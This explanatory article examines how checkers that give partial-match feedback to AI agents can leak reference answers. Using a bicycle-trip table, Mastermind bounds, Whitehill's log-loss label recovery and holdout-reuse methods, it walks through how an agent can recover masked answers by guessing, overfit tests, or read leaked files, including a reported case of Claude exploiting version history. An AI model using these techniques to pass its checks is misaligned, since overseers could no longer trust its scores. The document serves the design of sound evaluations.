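# Partial-match feedback to AI agents: showing what is right without giving away the answer

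## Checkers, references and what feedback can reveal

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. At each step it reads files, runs commands or calls other tools, then uses the results to choose its next action. In many settings the agent can submit its work more than once. After each submission, a program called the checker compares the work with a stored correct output, called the reference, and sends a reply that the agent uses to revise its work. In partial-match feedback, the reply shows which components of the submission, such as table cells or form fields, match the reference, but hides the correct values of those that don't.

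Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, put the loop into one line:

*a*ₜ ~ P(*a*ₜ | *Q*, (*a*₀, *f*₀), …, (*a*ₜ₋₁, *f*ₜ₋₁))

*Q* is the task, *a*ᵢ is attempt number *i*, and *f*ᵢ is the reply to it. Each new attempt depends on the task and all earlier attempts and replies, so even a checker that gives very short replies can have a large influence by the end of a long run.

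### A table with two wrong numbers

Suppose a bicycle-hire scheme has four stations and a folder of trip records. The agent has to count the trips that started at each station in March and submit the counts in a table. The correct counts are Abbey 412, Bridge 85, Castle 1,530 and Dock 267. The agent's first table has 412, 85, 1,574 and 259. The agent counted 44 duplicated lines in Castle's file and missed eight of Dock's trips, which were in a second file.

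A checker could send anything from no reply to the full reference. The last column below gives the number of different replies each kind of checker could send about a four-cell table, which is a rough measure of how much information one reply can carry.

| Level of detail | Reply to the first submission | Possible replies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (none) | 1 |
| Pass/fail | Fail | 2 |
| Number correct | 2 of 4 correct | 5 |
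| Which cells are correct | Abbey 412, Bridge 85, Castle ?, Dock ? | 16 |
| Direction of each error | Abbey 412, Bridge 85, Castle too high, Dock too low | 81 |
| Full expected table | Abbey 412, Bridge 85, Castle 1,530, Dock 267 | One for every possible table |

With no reply, the agent can only check its own work. It can recount the trips or look for odd lines in the files, and it may well find the duplicates, but it cannot confirm that it has finished. Some systems use a model's opinion in place of a checker's reply. *Autogenesis* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the agent's own underlying model judge each answer to multiple-choice science questions and competition mathematics problems, and uses the reference answers only for the final score. A favourable verdict of that kind may be detailed, but it carries no information about the reference.

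From "fail", the agent learns only that at least one of the four numbers is wrong. Fifteen patterns of right and wrong numbers remain possible, so the agent has to recheck every station. It also can't see its progress. If it removes Castle's duplicates and resubmits, the reply is still "fail" because Dock is still wrong. The agent may take that as evidence against a correct repair and undo it.

Reporting the number of correct cells solves this second problem because repairing Castle raises the count from two to three, which gives the agent a reason to keep the repair. It also narrows the first problem, from fifteen possible patterns to six. An agent with submissions to spare can resubmit the original table with an absurd value for Abbey. The count drops to one, so Abbey was right. The same test on Bridge also lowers the count. After these two extra submissions, the agent can infer that Castle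 and Dock are wrong, even though the replies contained only counts.

Partial-match feedback gives the agent that knowledge at once. Both the masked and the confirmed cells are useful. The confirmed ones suggest that the agent picked the right month and the right definition of a trip, so the fault is probably specific to Castle and Dock, and the agent should open those files.

Adding the direction of each error to the reply gives the agent another clue. "Too high" suggests that it counted something twice, and "too low" suggests that it missed something. Both hints are good in this case. Direction also makes guessing much faster, because each wrong guess rules out all the values on one side of it.

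The full table is the best debugging aid. The agent can subtract to find gaps of 44 and 8, then look for 44 surplus lines and 8 missing ones. But it can also copy 1,530 and 267 into its own table and submit them without fixing the error.

Teachers have long faced the same choices. *Focus on Formative Feedback* (Shute, 2008), a review of research on feedback to students, groups right/wrong replies and overall percentages under "verification". The classroom counterpart of partial-match feedback is "error flagging", which highlights the mistakes in a solution without giving the correct answer. Shute orders the types loosely by complexity, so giving the correct answer, a simple message for a student to take in, comes before error flagging. If the types were ordered by how much of the reference they reveal, error flagging would come before giving the correct answer.

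Components can be table cells, but in a programming task they are usually test cases, and the reply lists the tests that pass. In *RefineBench* (2025), a test of how well models revise their answers, they are items on a checklist. The model receives feedback on all the items it failed, on only some of them, or on none. The table of levels does not cover the second setting, in which the reply gives details about some errors and omits others.

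Whoever builds the checker also has to decide what counts as a match. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* mentions a benchmark whose grading rejected 96.12 because the reference was 96.124991…, though the two differed only by rounding. Such a rule fails a correct answer under pass/fail feedback, and under partial-match feedback it also sends the agent to one cell to look for an error that isn't there.

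### Why the checker withholds the reference

The full table would help the agent most, but the checker doesn't send it because an agent that can see the reference can copy it. A match would then no longer show that the agent counted any trips. Whoever set up the checker already has the right numbers and runs the agent for some other purpose. They may want to find out whether the agent can do this kind of work, or whether the trip records support the published figures. A copied table is useless for either purpose, but the checker would still accept it. Artisan, an agent described in *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (Baek and Pradel, 2026), works under this restriction. It has to reproduce tables from published papers, and it sees question marks in place of the digits.

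Any information about the reference that reaches the agent is a leak, whether it comes through the checker's reply or by another route. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) uses a narrower definition, counting only an explicit revelation of the true answer as leakage, and masks any passage of feedback that contains one. *Feedback Friction* (2025) likewise uses messages that identify errors without directly revealing the correct answer. The partial-match reply about Castle and Dock leaks nothing by this narrower standard, but it leaks a little by the broader one, because it proves to the agent that 412 and 85 are right, that Castle is not 1,574 and that Dock is not 259. The broader definition suits a loop better, because an agent can collect small leaks over many submissions and the narrow definition counts none of them.

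Masking the reply also leaves the other routes to the answer open. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect signals in radio-telescope data. The organisers had processed the files in order of their correct labels and had not reset the timestamps, so contestants could read the answers off the file dates. Anthropic reports a case closer to the bicycle example, in which its model Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by examining the version history left by earlier runs. If the bicycle folder contained last year's annual report with the March counts in it, the agent could copy them without needing the checker's reply. Detecting that takes a method check, a separate judgement of how the agent produced its output.

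### Recovering an answer and overfitting a test

An agent can end with a perfect match and an undone task in two ways that are easy to confuse.

The first is answer recovery, in which the agent works out the masked values from the checker's replies:

- *What the agent does:* it stops reading the trip records and submits 260, 261, 262 and so on for Dock until the checker confirms 267.
- *What comes of it:* every number in the table is right, and the agent never found Dock's second file.

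The second is test overfitting, in which the agent passes the checks used for feedback and fails other valid checks of the same task. For this the task has to be wider than the check. Suppose the scheme wants a program that counts trips in any month, and the checker runs the program on March only:

- *What the agent does:* it notices that Castle's duplicates come at the end of the March file, and it has the program drop the last 44 lines of any Castle file.
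- *What comes of it:* the March counts are right, and in April the program throws away 44 genuine trips.

In answer recovery, the agent either obtains a fixed hidden answer or does not. Test overfitting can happen without any such secret. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) defines it as code that passes the observed tests but fails hidden ones. In its example, a web framework displayed stored data with the wrong quotation marks, and the model could read the whole observed test, which checked one value, {"foo": "bar"}. The model's repair displayed that value correctly but failed on other cases in the hidden tests, including a list, a plain string and a value that is not valid JSON (the data format in question). Overfitting also doesn't require any intent to cheat. A careless programmer can write what *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) calls an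 "overfitting patch", meaning any fix that passes all available tests but is still incorrect.

The two failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with the other. The obvious defences against recovery are to mask more of the reply or to allow fewer submissions. If the checker allows three submissions, the agent that was counting upwards from 260 gets no further than 262. Neither defence would prevent the program that drops 44 lines, because the agent could have written it on the first try, before the checker had sent any reply.

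Checking more cases helps against overfitting, but it doesn't prevent guessing if the reply marks each answer separately. Running the program on April and May as well as March would expose the 44-line rule. But if the task is the original table of March counts, extended from four stations to forty, and the reply marks each cell, the agent can try a new guess in every unconfirmed cell with each submission. The longer table therefore doesn't make any individual cell harder to guess.

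The two failures can also occur together. An agent that has recovered the four March numbers can write a program that ignores its input and prints them. That program is completely overfitted, and a check on April would catch it. The April check works only because the agent had to submit a program. If the agent submits only a table of March numbers, there is nothing to run on April, and a recovered answer is identical to an honestly computed one.

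### Holdouts, adaptive reuse and transcripts

The April records in this example are a holdout, meaning data or tests kept out of the feedback loop and used only to measure the final result. A score on data that shaped the work is a poor guide to performance on other data. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that a holdout score estimates true performance accurately only when the model is independent of the holdout data. Hardt's main example is a machine-learning competition in which teams repeatedly submit models and see each model's score on hidden data. Once a team changes its model because of an earlier score, the model depends on the hidden data, even though nobody on the team has seen that data.

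That practice is adaptive reuse, which means checking many submissions against the same data when each submission depends on earlier replies. If the agent writes ten programs in advance and the scheme runs them all on April, the reuse is not adaptive, and a statistician can correct for the best of the ten looking somewhat better than it is. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) note in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that this correction is easy when the full set of candidates is known and independent of the holdout, but that it does not carry over to the adaptive case. If the scheme instead runs one program on April, reports "fail" to the agent and accepts a second attempt, that attempt can depend on the April result. The April records are still hidden, but they are no longer a holdout in the strict sense, and a clean final measurement needs the May records.

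A transcript is the full sequence of replies the checker has sent the agent so far in a run. Dwork and colleagues use the word in nearly the same sense, for the record of an exchange between a data analyst and a holdout. Anthropic uses it much more broadly, for the complete record of a run, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls.

The whole transcript is a better measure of how much a checker gives away than a single reply. If the agent in the bicycle example can make up to ten submissions and stops when it passes, pass/fail feedback allows only eleven transcripts, because the pass comes at one of the ten submissions or never. Under partial-match feedback, if the agent keeps every value the checker confirms, each of the four cells has its own eleven possibilities, which makes 11⁴, or 14,641, transcripts. The masked replies can therefore steer the agent in 14,641 different ways, even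 though they never print a correct value that it has not already submitted.

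## How partial-match feedback lets an agent recover the answer by guessing

Whether an agent can practically recover an answer by guessing, as with Dock's 267, depends on how many submissions it needs. To work that out, we treat the reference as a fixed secret with *m* components, each with *k* possible values, and assume that the agent starts with no idea which values are more likely.

Under pass/fail feedback, the agent has to get every cell right in the same submission. A table with *m* cells and *k* possible values per cell has *k*ᵐ combinations, and in the worst case the agent tries them all. Partial-match feedback lets the agent search all the cells in parallel. It submits the first possible value in every cell, keeps the values that the checker confirms, tries the second value in the remaining cells, and so on. Every cell is correct by the *k*th submission, however long the table is.

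If an answer consists of ten cells that each hold a single digit, an agent that gets only pass/fail feedback could need up to 10 billion submissions to find it, which would take about 317 years at one per second. If the checker marks each cell as right or wrong, the agent needs at most ten submissions.

These figures are for an agent that keeps track of what the checker has rejected. Language models often fail to eliminate rejected answers, but an agent that can run code can use a short script to do it.

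### When the checker reports only the number correct

The board game Mastermind closely resembles a checker that reports how many components are right but not which ones. One player hides a code of four pegs, each in one of six colours, and the other tries to guess it. After each guess, the first player announces the number of "black hits" (right colour, right place) and "white hits" (right colour, wrong place). There are 6⁴, or 1,296, possible codes.

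Knuth (1976) proved in *The Computer as Master Mind* that the guesser can always win in five moves. At each turn, Knuth's strategy picks the guess that would leave the fewest possible codes in the worst case. In one sample game, with numbers for colours, the guesser opens with 1122 and gets one black hit, which leaves 256 codes. The second guess, 1344, gets one white hit and leaves 44. The third, 3526, gets one black and two white hits and leaves seven. The fourth, 1462, cannot be the code because it contradicts the earlier replies, but each of the seven remaining codes would produce a different reply to it, so the fifth guess is certain to be right.

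If the reply instead marked each peg right or wrong and gave no white hits, the guesser could need six moves, because one position might have to go through all six colours. So in the original game the guesser loses nothing by not knowing which pegs are right. This is partly because of the white hits, and a checker for tables would rarely have an equivalent. Mathematicians also study a version with only black hits, which is the better model for a reply such as "2 of 4 correct".

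In that version, the agent can halve the search. Suppose it submits 7 in all ten cells and the count is two. It then submits 7 in the first five cells and fills the last five with a digit that scored zero earlier. The new count shows how many of the two sevens are in the first half, and further halving finds them. *Playing Mastermind with Many Colors* (Doerr, Doerr and colleagues, 2012) gives the best guarantees that mathematicians had proved for any size of game. When *k* is no larger than *m*, the agent needs at most *m*⌈log₂*k*⌉ + *k* submissions, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. When *k* is larger, it needs at most *m*⌈log₂*m*⌉ − *m* + *k* + 1. The table compares these guarantees with the worst cases for the other two kinds of reply.

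| Reference | Each cell marked | Number correct | Pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cells, 10 values each | 10 | At most 50 | 10 billion |
| 10 cells, 1 million values each | 1,000,000 | At most 1,000,031 | 10⁶⁰ |
| 1,000 cells, 10 values each | 10 | At most 4,010 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |

In the middle row, withholding the positions adds only 31 submissions to the million the guesser already needs, because almost all of them go to trying values, which the agent has to do under either kind of reply. In the bottom row, a count from 0 to 1,000 carries too little information to determine a thousand digits quickly, and no strategy can guarantee success in fewer than 334 submissions. Replying with only a count therefore gives real protection to a long table of small values, but almost none to a short table of large values.

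Chvátal (1983), in *Mastermind*, studied games with far more positions than colours. For any small positive ε, a large enough *m* and *k* below *m*¹⁻ᵉ (with ε as the e in the exponent), at most

(6 + ε) · *m* log *k* / (log *m* − log *k*)

guesses are enough to tell every code from every other. With *k* fixed, that number grows slightly more slowly than the number of cells. The agent could also write all of these submissions in advance, before it had seen a single reply. Martinsson and Su (2020), in *Mastermind with a Linear Number of Queries*, settled the general case almost 40 years later. With counts alone, the number of guesses is of the order of *m* log *k* / log *m* + *k*. The lone *k* at the end is the cost of trying every value, and it takes over when the value set is large.

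Security researchers use the same model for more sensitive secrets. *On the Algorithmic Complexity of the Mastermind Game with Black-Peg Results* (2009) considers a database owner who compares a series of strings with someone's private string and learns only a similarity score each time. Doerr and colleagues mention applications to DNA sequences and bank PINs.

### Why the number of possible values matters more than the mask

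Information theory puts a number on what one reply is worth. *Intrinsic Information Flow in Structureless NP Search* (2026) applies it to a yes/no test of one candidate among many. If all *k* values are equally likely, a guess is right with probability *p* = 1/*k*, and the reply carries on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

If a cell has ten equally likely values, learning whether one guess is right gives the agent an average of about 0.47 bits of the 3.3 it needs to identify the value. If the cell has a million equally likely values, the same feedback gives about 0.00002 bits of the 20 it needs. The checker masks both cells in the same way, but an agent guessing among a million values already expects to be wrong, so it learns almost nothing from a "wrong".

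No mask can hide the answer to a yes/no field if the checker marks each field right or wrong. If "yes" is wrong, the answer is "no", so one reply reveals a whole column of such fields.

The relevant *k* is the number of values the agent still finds plausible, which may be much smaller than the number that would fit in the cell. A percentage with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, and fewer if the agent knows roughly what to expect. An agent that has 259 for Dock and believes this is within 20 of the correct value has only 40 other candidates. An agent that has done most of the task honestly is therefore also in the best position to guess the rest, which is a problem for whoever designs the checker.

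### Small design choices for a six-digit number

Small changes to the checker can make a six-digit cell much easier to guess, even though the cell could hold any of the 900,000 numbers from 100,000 to 999,999.

| What the checker does | Most submissions needed |
|---|---|
| Marks only the whole number | 900,000 |
| Marks each digit | 10 |
| Replies "too high" or "too low" | 20 |
| Accepts anything within 1% | 116 |
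| Accepts anything within 1% and replies "too high" or "too low" | 7 |

When feedback marks each digit of a six-digit number as right or wrong, the agent can search for all six digits at the same time. Feedback of "too high" or "too low" lets the agent halve the range with each guess. Nineteen guesses can cover only 524,287 candidates this way, but twenty can cover 1,048,575, which is enough for any six-digit number.

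The 1% tolerance also makes guessing easier, though less obviously. A guess *g* passes whenever the reference lies between *g*/1.01 and *g*/0.99, a range whose top is about 2.02% above its bottom. The agent can therefore raise its guess by 2.02% at a time without skipping any values, and 116 guesses cover everything from 100,000 to a million. A seventh digit would add only about 115 guesses, whereas it would multiply the number of candidates by ten if an exact match were required.

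Checkers often need some tolerance, because results can vary slightly between runs and an exact match can reject a correctly rounded number. When rounding is the only problem, the checker can round both numbers to the same precision before comparing them, which is much stricter than allowing a percentage error. When it confirms a cell, it should repeat the agent's number, because printing the stored number would reveal the exact answer to an agent whose guess was 1% off.

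### Leaks that need few guesses or none

The shape of a mask can narrow down the possible values. Artisan, the table-reproducing agent that Baek and Pradel built, sees one question mark per digit with the commas left in, so ???,??? has to be a six-digit number. This helps little with long numbers. If the agent already knew that the value was below a million, the six question marks rule out only a tenth of the candidates. But a single question mark leaves only ten candidates, so the agent can find the value in at most ten submissions.

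Visible totals also help an agent work out masked values. Suppose the bicycle scheme's table shows a total of 2,294 trips and the checker has confirmed Abbey's 412 and Bridge's 85. Castle and Dock must then add up to 1,797, so an agent that finds one can get the other by subtraction. If a five-by-five grid shows all its row and column totals, its 25 masked cells contain only 16 independent unknowns.

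The agent may also find the answer elsewhere in its materials, such as the abstract of the paper whose table it is supposed to reproduce. Sometimes the name of the task is enough to reveal the answer. *What Are LLM Agents Actually Learning on Low-Budget Molecular Optimization Benchmarks?* (2026) examines PMO, a set of 23 tasks in which an agent proposes molecules and receives a numerical score for each. One task, "celecoxib_rediscovery", scores molecules by their similarity to the drug celecoxib. A language model that reads this name may be able to write down the drug's structure from memory. Developers typically also describe the score in the prompt and list some reference compounds, which may include celecoxib itself.

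To measure the effect, the study tested an agent under all four combinations of showing or hiding the task names and showing or hiding the reference compounds. It also ran a baseline without a language model, which submits the reference, a few starting molecules and one-atom variations on the best of them. According to the study, these leaks account for most of the apparent gain from using language-model agents on the benchmark. Masking more of the checker's replies would not have helped, because the leaks were in the prompt.

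### Hidden labels from a precise score

Even without a mark for each item, a single score for the whole submission can reveal a great deal about the answers through its decimal places. The standard example is log-loss, a common measure in machine-learning contests. For each item, such as a medical image, the contestant submits a probability for every possible class. The scoring program takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the contestant gave the true class, then averages the results over all items, so a perfect submission scores zero.

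*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) shows how a contestant can recover labels from a log-loss score, using an example with two items and three classes. The contestant gives the first item probabilities of *e*⁻² for class 1, *e*⁻¹ for class 2 and the remainder for class 3, and gives the second item *e*⁻⁸, *e*⁻⁴ and the remainder. The first item then adds 2 to the total loss if it is class 1, 1 if it is class 2 and about 0.70 if it is class 3. The second adds 8, 4 or about 0.02. The nine possible combinations give nine different totals. Log-loss is the average over the two items, so a score of 3 means a total of 6, which can only be 2 + 4. The first item is therefore class 1 and the second is class 2.

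Whitehill then tried this in a live contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts such competitions. The task was to sort cervical scans into three categories. In the first stage, contestants could submit up to five times a day, and Kaggle reported the log-loss on all 512 test images.

In each submission, Whitehill entered the labels already known, which added almost nothing to the loss. A small batch of new images got specially chosen probabilities, and the rest got one third for each class, which adds the same amount whatever the true label is. Whitehill could then subtract the known amounts from the score and compare the remainder with the loss that each possible labelling of the batch would produce. Most batches had six images and therefore 3⁶, or 729, possible labellings. With seven images, Whitehill could not find probabilities that kept all 2,187 scores far enough apart.

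After 98 rounds, and without training a classifier, Whitehill had all 512 labels and a log-loss of 0.00000, which ranked fourth out of 848 on the first-stage leaderboard. Five submissions a day were enough, since 98 rounds take only 20 days at that rate. However, the first stage was mostly meant to show contestants how they were doing. The final ranking used a larger test set, of which the 512 images made up a quarter, and Whitehill dropped to 225th.

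With unlimited numerical precision, one submission would be enough to recover every answer. In *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores*, Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021) assign a different prime number *p* to each yes/no item and submit the probability *p*/(1 + *p*). Algebra then turns the reported score into the product of the primes whose items are "yes". With five items and the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, a product of 165 can only be 3 × 5 × 11, so the second, third and fifth items are "yes". Limited precision forces the attacker to split the items over several submissions. Aggarwal and colleagues also prove that recovery remains possible when the organiser adds a bounded amount of noise to the scores, though it takes more submissions or much more computation. Rounding the scores or adding noise therefore slows the attack but doesn't prevent it.

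### What the defences cost an honest agent

Marking whole cells instead of individual digits is the defence that hinders an honest agent least. It raises the worst case for a six-digit number from 10 guesses to 900,000, and removes very little information that an honest agent could use. For example, Castle's wrong count of 1,574 shares its first two digits with the correct 1,530 only by coincidence, so knowing they matched would not have led the agent to the 44 duplicated lines. A mask of fixed length also hides the number of digits. The agent then can't tell from the mask whether the cell should read 0.43 or 43%, so the instructions have to give the unit and the number of decimal places.

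How well a submission limit works again depends on the value set. With *s* submissions, an agent that guesses blindly finds a *k*-valued cell with probability *s*/*k*, or with certainty once *s* reaches *k*. Thirty submissions give it one chance in 30,000 of finding a fully masked six-digit number, but they are more than enough to find a single digit, or a six-digit number if the feedback includes "too high" and "too low". If each cell has 100 possible values, the agent finds each one with probability 0.3. In a table of ten such cells, it will confirm three on average, but its chance of completing the table is about six in a million. If someone reuses the confirmed cells from a failed run, some of them may be guesses.

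The limit also has to cover the total number of submissions. Contest organisers often set a daily limit, such as the three submissions a day in *Fake or Real* (2025), a European Space Agency contest on Kaggle, but Whitehill's case shows that this does little to restrict guessing over several weeks. A limit on each contestant also doesn't limit what all of them learn together. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. That is enough for scores to drift upwards even if nobody is trying to recover an answer. The equivalent for agents is a series of runs that share notes or files, so each new run starts with everything the last one learned.

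Limits hinder honest agents most on the hardest tasks, where they need the most attempts. When Baek and Pradel compared Artisan with other agents, ten of the tasks defeated all of them, and on four of those ten Artisan ran into its limit of 30 steps. A step limit is also a poor way to stop guessing, because it counts reading files and running experiments, which a guessing agent can skip. A limit on submissions alone restricts a guessing agent more than an honest one.

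Making feedback coarser is often a poor tradeoff. Replacing per-cell marks with a count of correct cells hides where the errors are, which is what an honest agent most needs to know, so it has to use submissions to find them. The change barely slows a guesser facing ten cells with a million possible values each. Pass/fail feedback does stop the guesser, but it also prevents an honest agent from seeing that a partial repair has worked.

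Whitehill recommends leaving the feedback unchanged and judging contestants only on data that the scoring program never reported on. Kaggle normally does this. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes how the site also scores every submission on a separate test set and hides that score during the contest. A checker for tables could similarly mark half the cells during the run and compare the other half only at the end. A guesser then cannot search the unmarked half, provided that no totals connect the two. An honest agent gets no help with those cells either, so an error confined to them will go uncaught until the final check.

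Unlike these defences, which all try to keep the value secret, a method check doesn't depend on secrecy, so it is the only one that works for yes/no fields and single digits. The agent has to submit a program that computes the table, and a judge reads the program and can reject it if it merely prints numbers. In a test by Baek and Pradel, a language model acting as judge wrongly rejected 2 of 60 genuine scripts as copies and accepted 3 of 30 actual copies. An honest agent therefore runs a small risk of having to redo sound work, and it has to write a readable program even when the user only wanted the numbers.

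An agent that guesses by adjusting its program is harder to catch. It could vary the shortest journey that counts as a trip until its figure for Dock is 267, then submit a script that does compute every number from the records. The final script would look fine, but forty different cut-offs in a row in the earlier submissions would reveal the search. Two or three would be ordinary debugging.

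## How repeated feedback weakens a test score, in theory

So far the agent has been guessing one fixed answer, but many checkers run a program on a sample of cases and report how many it gets right. Suppose the bicycle scheme has grown to thousands of stations, and the agent must write a program that counts the trips for any station in any month. The checker runs the program on 5,000 station-months picked at random from all the records. The program's measured score is the share of these it gets right. The scheme's operators want to know its true score, the share it would get right across all the records.

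If the agent wrote the program before anyone picked the sample, the measured score is an unbiased estimate of the true score, meaning it is right on average. With a true score of 80% and 5,000 cases, luck typically moves the measured score up or down by about 0.6 percentage points.

Suppose the agent submits two equally good versions, sees scores of 80.5% and 79.6%, and continues from the first. Its score is probably too high by chance. The agent then edits that version and keeps whatever raises the score again. Some of these edits improve the program, while others only suit the 5,000 cases. Each new edit builds on the ones the agent kept, so the chance gains accumulate. Adaptive data analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how large the resulting error in the score can become and how to limit it.

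### A good score from random answers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that earns a good score without looking at a single question. Suppose a test has *n* yes/no questions with hidden answers. The attacker then does the following:

1. Submit *k* lists of random answers.
2. Throw away every list that scored below half.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the remaining lists.

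With 4,000 questions, a random list usually scores within a point or so of 50%. The lists that the attacker keeps beat chance by about 0.6 points on average. Each is hardly better than a coin flip on any given question, but a majority vote among hundreds of them combines their small advantages into a gain that grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). After 1,000 random lists, the combined list should score about 61%, although its accuracy on new questions is still 50%.

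The attacker only needs to know whether each list scored above 50%, so reporting the score to fewer decimal places offers little protection. Blum and Hardt tried the attack on a simulated contest with 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The leaderboard greatly overstated the final submission's accuracy, which remained about 50% on the other 8,000 labels.

An analyst can make the same mistake without meaning to cheat. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 attributes, all of them pure noise. The analyst looks for attributes that seem to predict the label in the training data, keeps those that also seem to predict it in the holdout, and combines 500 of them by vote. No classifier can have a true accuracy above 50% on this data, but this one scores above 63% on the holdout. Each attribute acts like a random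 list, and the score is inflated because the analyst used the holdout to choose which attributes to keep.

### Counting the possible transcripts

An agent can use the replies in any way it likes, which seems to make the damage impossible to limit. However, if the replies are its only source of information about the sample, its final submission can depend on the sample only through the transcript, and there are only so many transcripts. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, state the resulting bound, which they credit to Dwork and colleagues. It takes four steps:

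1. Start with one submission that the agent wrote before anyone picked the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that its measured and true scores differ by more than ε to 2*e*^(−2*n*ε²).
2. Hold everything about the agent fixed except the replies, including its random seeds. Each transcript then leads to one particular final submission. If there are *M* possible transcripts, someone could feed the agent every sequence of made-up replies and list all *M* submissions before picking the sample.
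3. The first step applies to every submission on that list. The chance that at least one of them is off by more than ε is therefore at most 2*Me*^(−2*n*ε²). Whatever the agent really submits is on the list.
4. Set this chance equal to *d* and solve for ε.

With probability at least 1 − *d*, the gap between the measured and true scores is then at most

√(ln(2*M*/*d*) / (2*n*)).

The table shows this for *n* = 5,000 and *d* = 0.05. A component here could be a region of the country, which the checker marks as right if the program counts enough of the region's stations correctly.

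| What the agent receives | Possible transcripts | Largest gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one fixed submission) | 1 | 1.9 |
| Up to 50 pass/fail replies, stopping at the first pass | 51 | 2.8 |
| 50 one-bit replies (better than the best so far, or not) | 2⁵⁰ | 6.2 |
| 50 scores, rounded to a whole percentage | 101⁵⁰ | 15.3 |
| 50 replies that each mark ten components | 2⁵⁰⁰ | 18.7 |
| 50 exact scores | 5,001⁵⁰ | 20.7 |

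Marking ten components instead of sending one bit triples the possible gap, and bringing the gap back down to 6.2 points would take about 46,000 cases. If the checker marked all 5,000 cases separately, the bound would exceed 100 points after three replies, so it would guarantee nothing.

Pass/fail feedback weakens a test score very little by this measure. Until the first pass, every reply is "fail", so the agent could have written the whole series of attempts in advance.

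The figures are upper limits, and an agent that uses detailed replies sensibly may end up with a far smaller gap. They also hold only if the cases are independent draws from the wider task, the limit on submissions is set before the run, and the agent learns about the cases only through the replies. These conditions are easy to break. Bertran and colleagues point out that a language model that memorised test data during its original training has information about the cases that the count does not include.

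### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues looked for a way to answer a large number of questions about the same holdout without wearing it out. Their method, Thresholdout, requires the agent to have training cases of its own with known answers. For each program, the checker computes one score on the training cases and one on the holdout, then compares them:

- If the two scores are close, it replies with the training score. The agent could have worked that out itself, so it learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
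- If they are far apart, the program has overfitted the training cases. The checker replies with the holdout score plus some random noise, and takes one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The checker also adds noise to the threshold for "close". Together, the two kinds of noise provide differential privacy, which means replacing any one holdout case would barely change the probability of any reply, so an agent can't tune its program to individual cases. The number of questions the method can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of those questions expose overfitting.

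In the experiment with pure noise, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. The accuracy it reported could still be off by up to four points, because the threshold for "close" was 0.04. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The experiment used less noise than the proof requires, and the proof's constants are much too conservative for everyday use. For 50 questions, answers accurate to within five points, a 5% risk of failure and a budget of one, the proof requires about five million holdout cases. Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler method, SparseValidate, which adds no noise. It answers yes/no questions about the holdout, such as whether a program has overfitted, and stops after a set number *B* of "yes" answers. With *m* questions, this limits the number of possible transcripts to about *m*ᴮ instead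 of 2ᵐ.

### The Ladder and one-bit feedback

Under standard assumptions from cryptography, no efficient method can accurately score many more than *n*² adaptively chosen submissions. But a leaderboard only needs an accurate score for the best submission so far. Blum and Hardt's Ladder avoids the limit by storing the best score and comparing each new submission's score with it. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score.

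The proof again works by counting transcripts. With a margin of five points, the published score can improve only about 20 times, however many submissions arrive. A transcript can therefore be described by listing when those improvements happened and what the new scores were. The resulting error is on the order of (ln(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3) for *k* submissions, so it hardly grows with *k*. Under the random-answer attack, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows like √*k*.

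The Ladder's advantage appears only in long runs. For 5,000 cases, *d* = 0.05 and the best choice of margin, its theorem allows an error of about 18.5 points after 50 submissions, much worse than the 6.2 points for plain one-bit replies. After a million submissions, it allows only about 24 points, while a million unrestricted one-bit replies would leave no guarantee.

Blum and Hardt also tested a version that sets its own margin based on the spread of the differences between submissions. When they reran a Kaggle contest on photo quality with it, the rankings barely changed, and the few swaps near the top were not statistically significant. Contestants would therefore have lost little reliable information.

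Later work found weaknesses. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw that lets contestants overfit the Ladder badly when the sample is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of cases needed for a given accuracy rises in proportion to the number of accounts a single contestant has.

Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, adds random noise to both the comparison and the published score. This reduces the error from the order of *n*^(−1/3) to *n*^(−0.4), ignoring logarithms. Halving the error then takes about 5.7 times as many cases instead of eight, compared with four for submissions fixed in advance. Hardt also proves that no leaderboard can improve on *n*^(−1/3) if its published scores stay close to the measured ones, so a smaller error requires some distortion. Improving on *n*^(−0.4) would mean improving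 the best known methods for the general problem of adaptive data analysis, which researchers had failed to do for years.

In the one-bit version by Bertran and colleagues, the agent learns only whether each submission beat the best one so far, and the run ends after 50 submissions or seven improvements, whichever comes first. The limit on improvements makes the bound tighter than the table's 6.2 points by reducing the number of possible transcripts. Fifty unrestricted yes/no replies allow about a million billion transcripts. But the first submission always counts as an improvement, so the transcript of a run with seven improvements depends only on which of the other 49 submissions produced the remaining six, and there are about 14 million ways to choose them.

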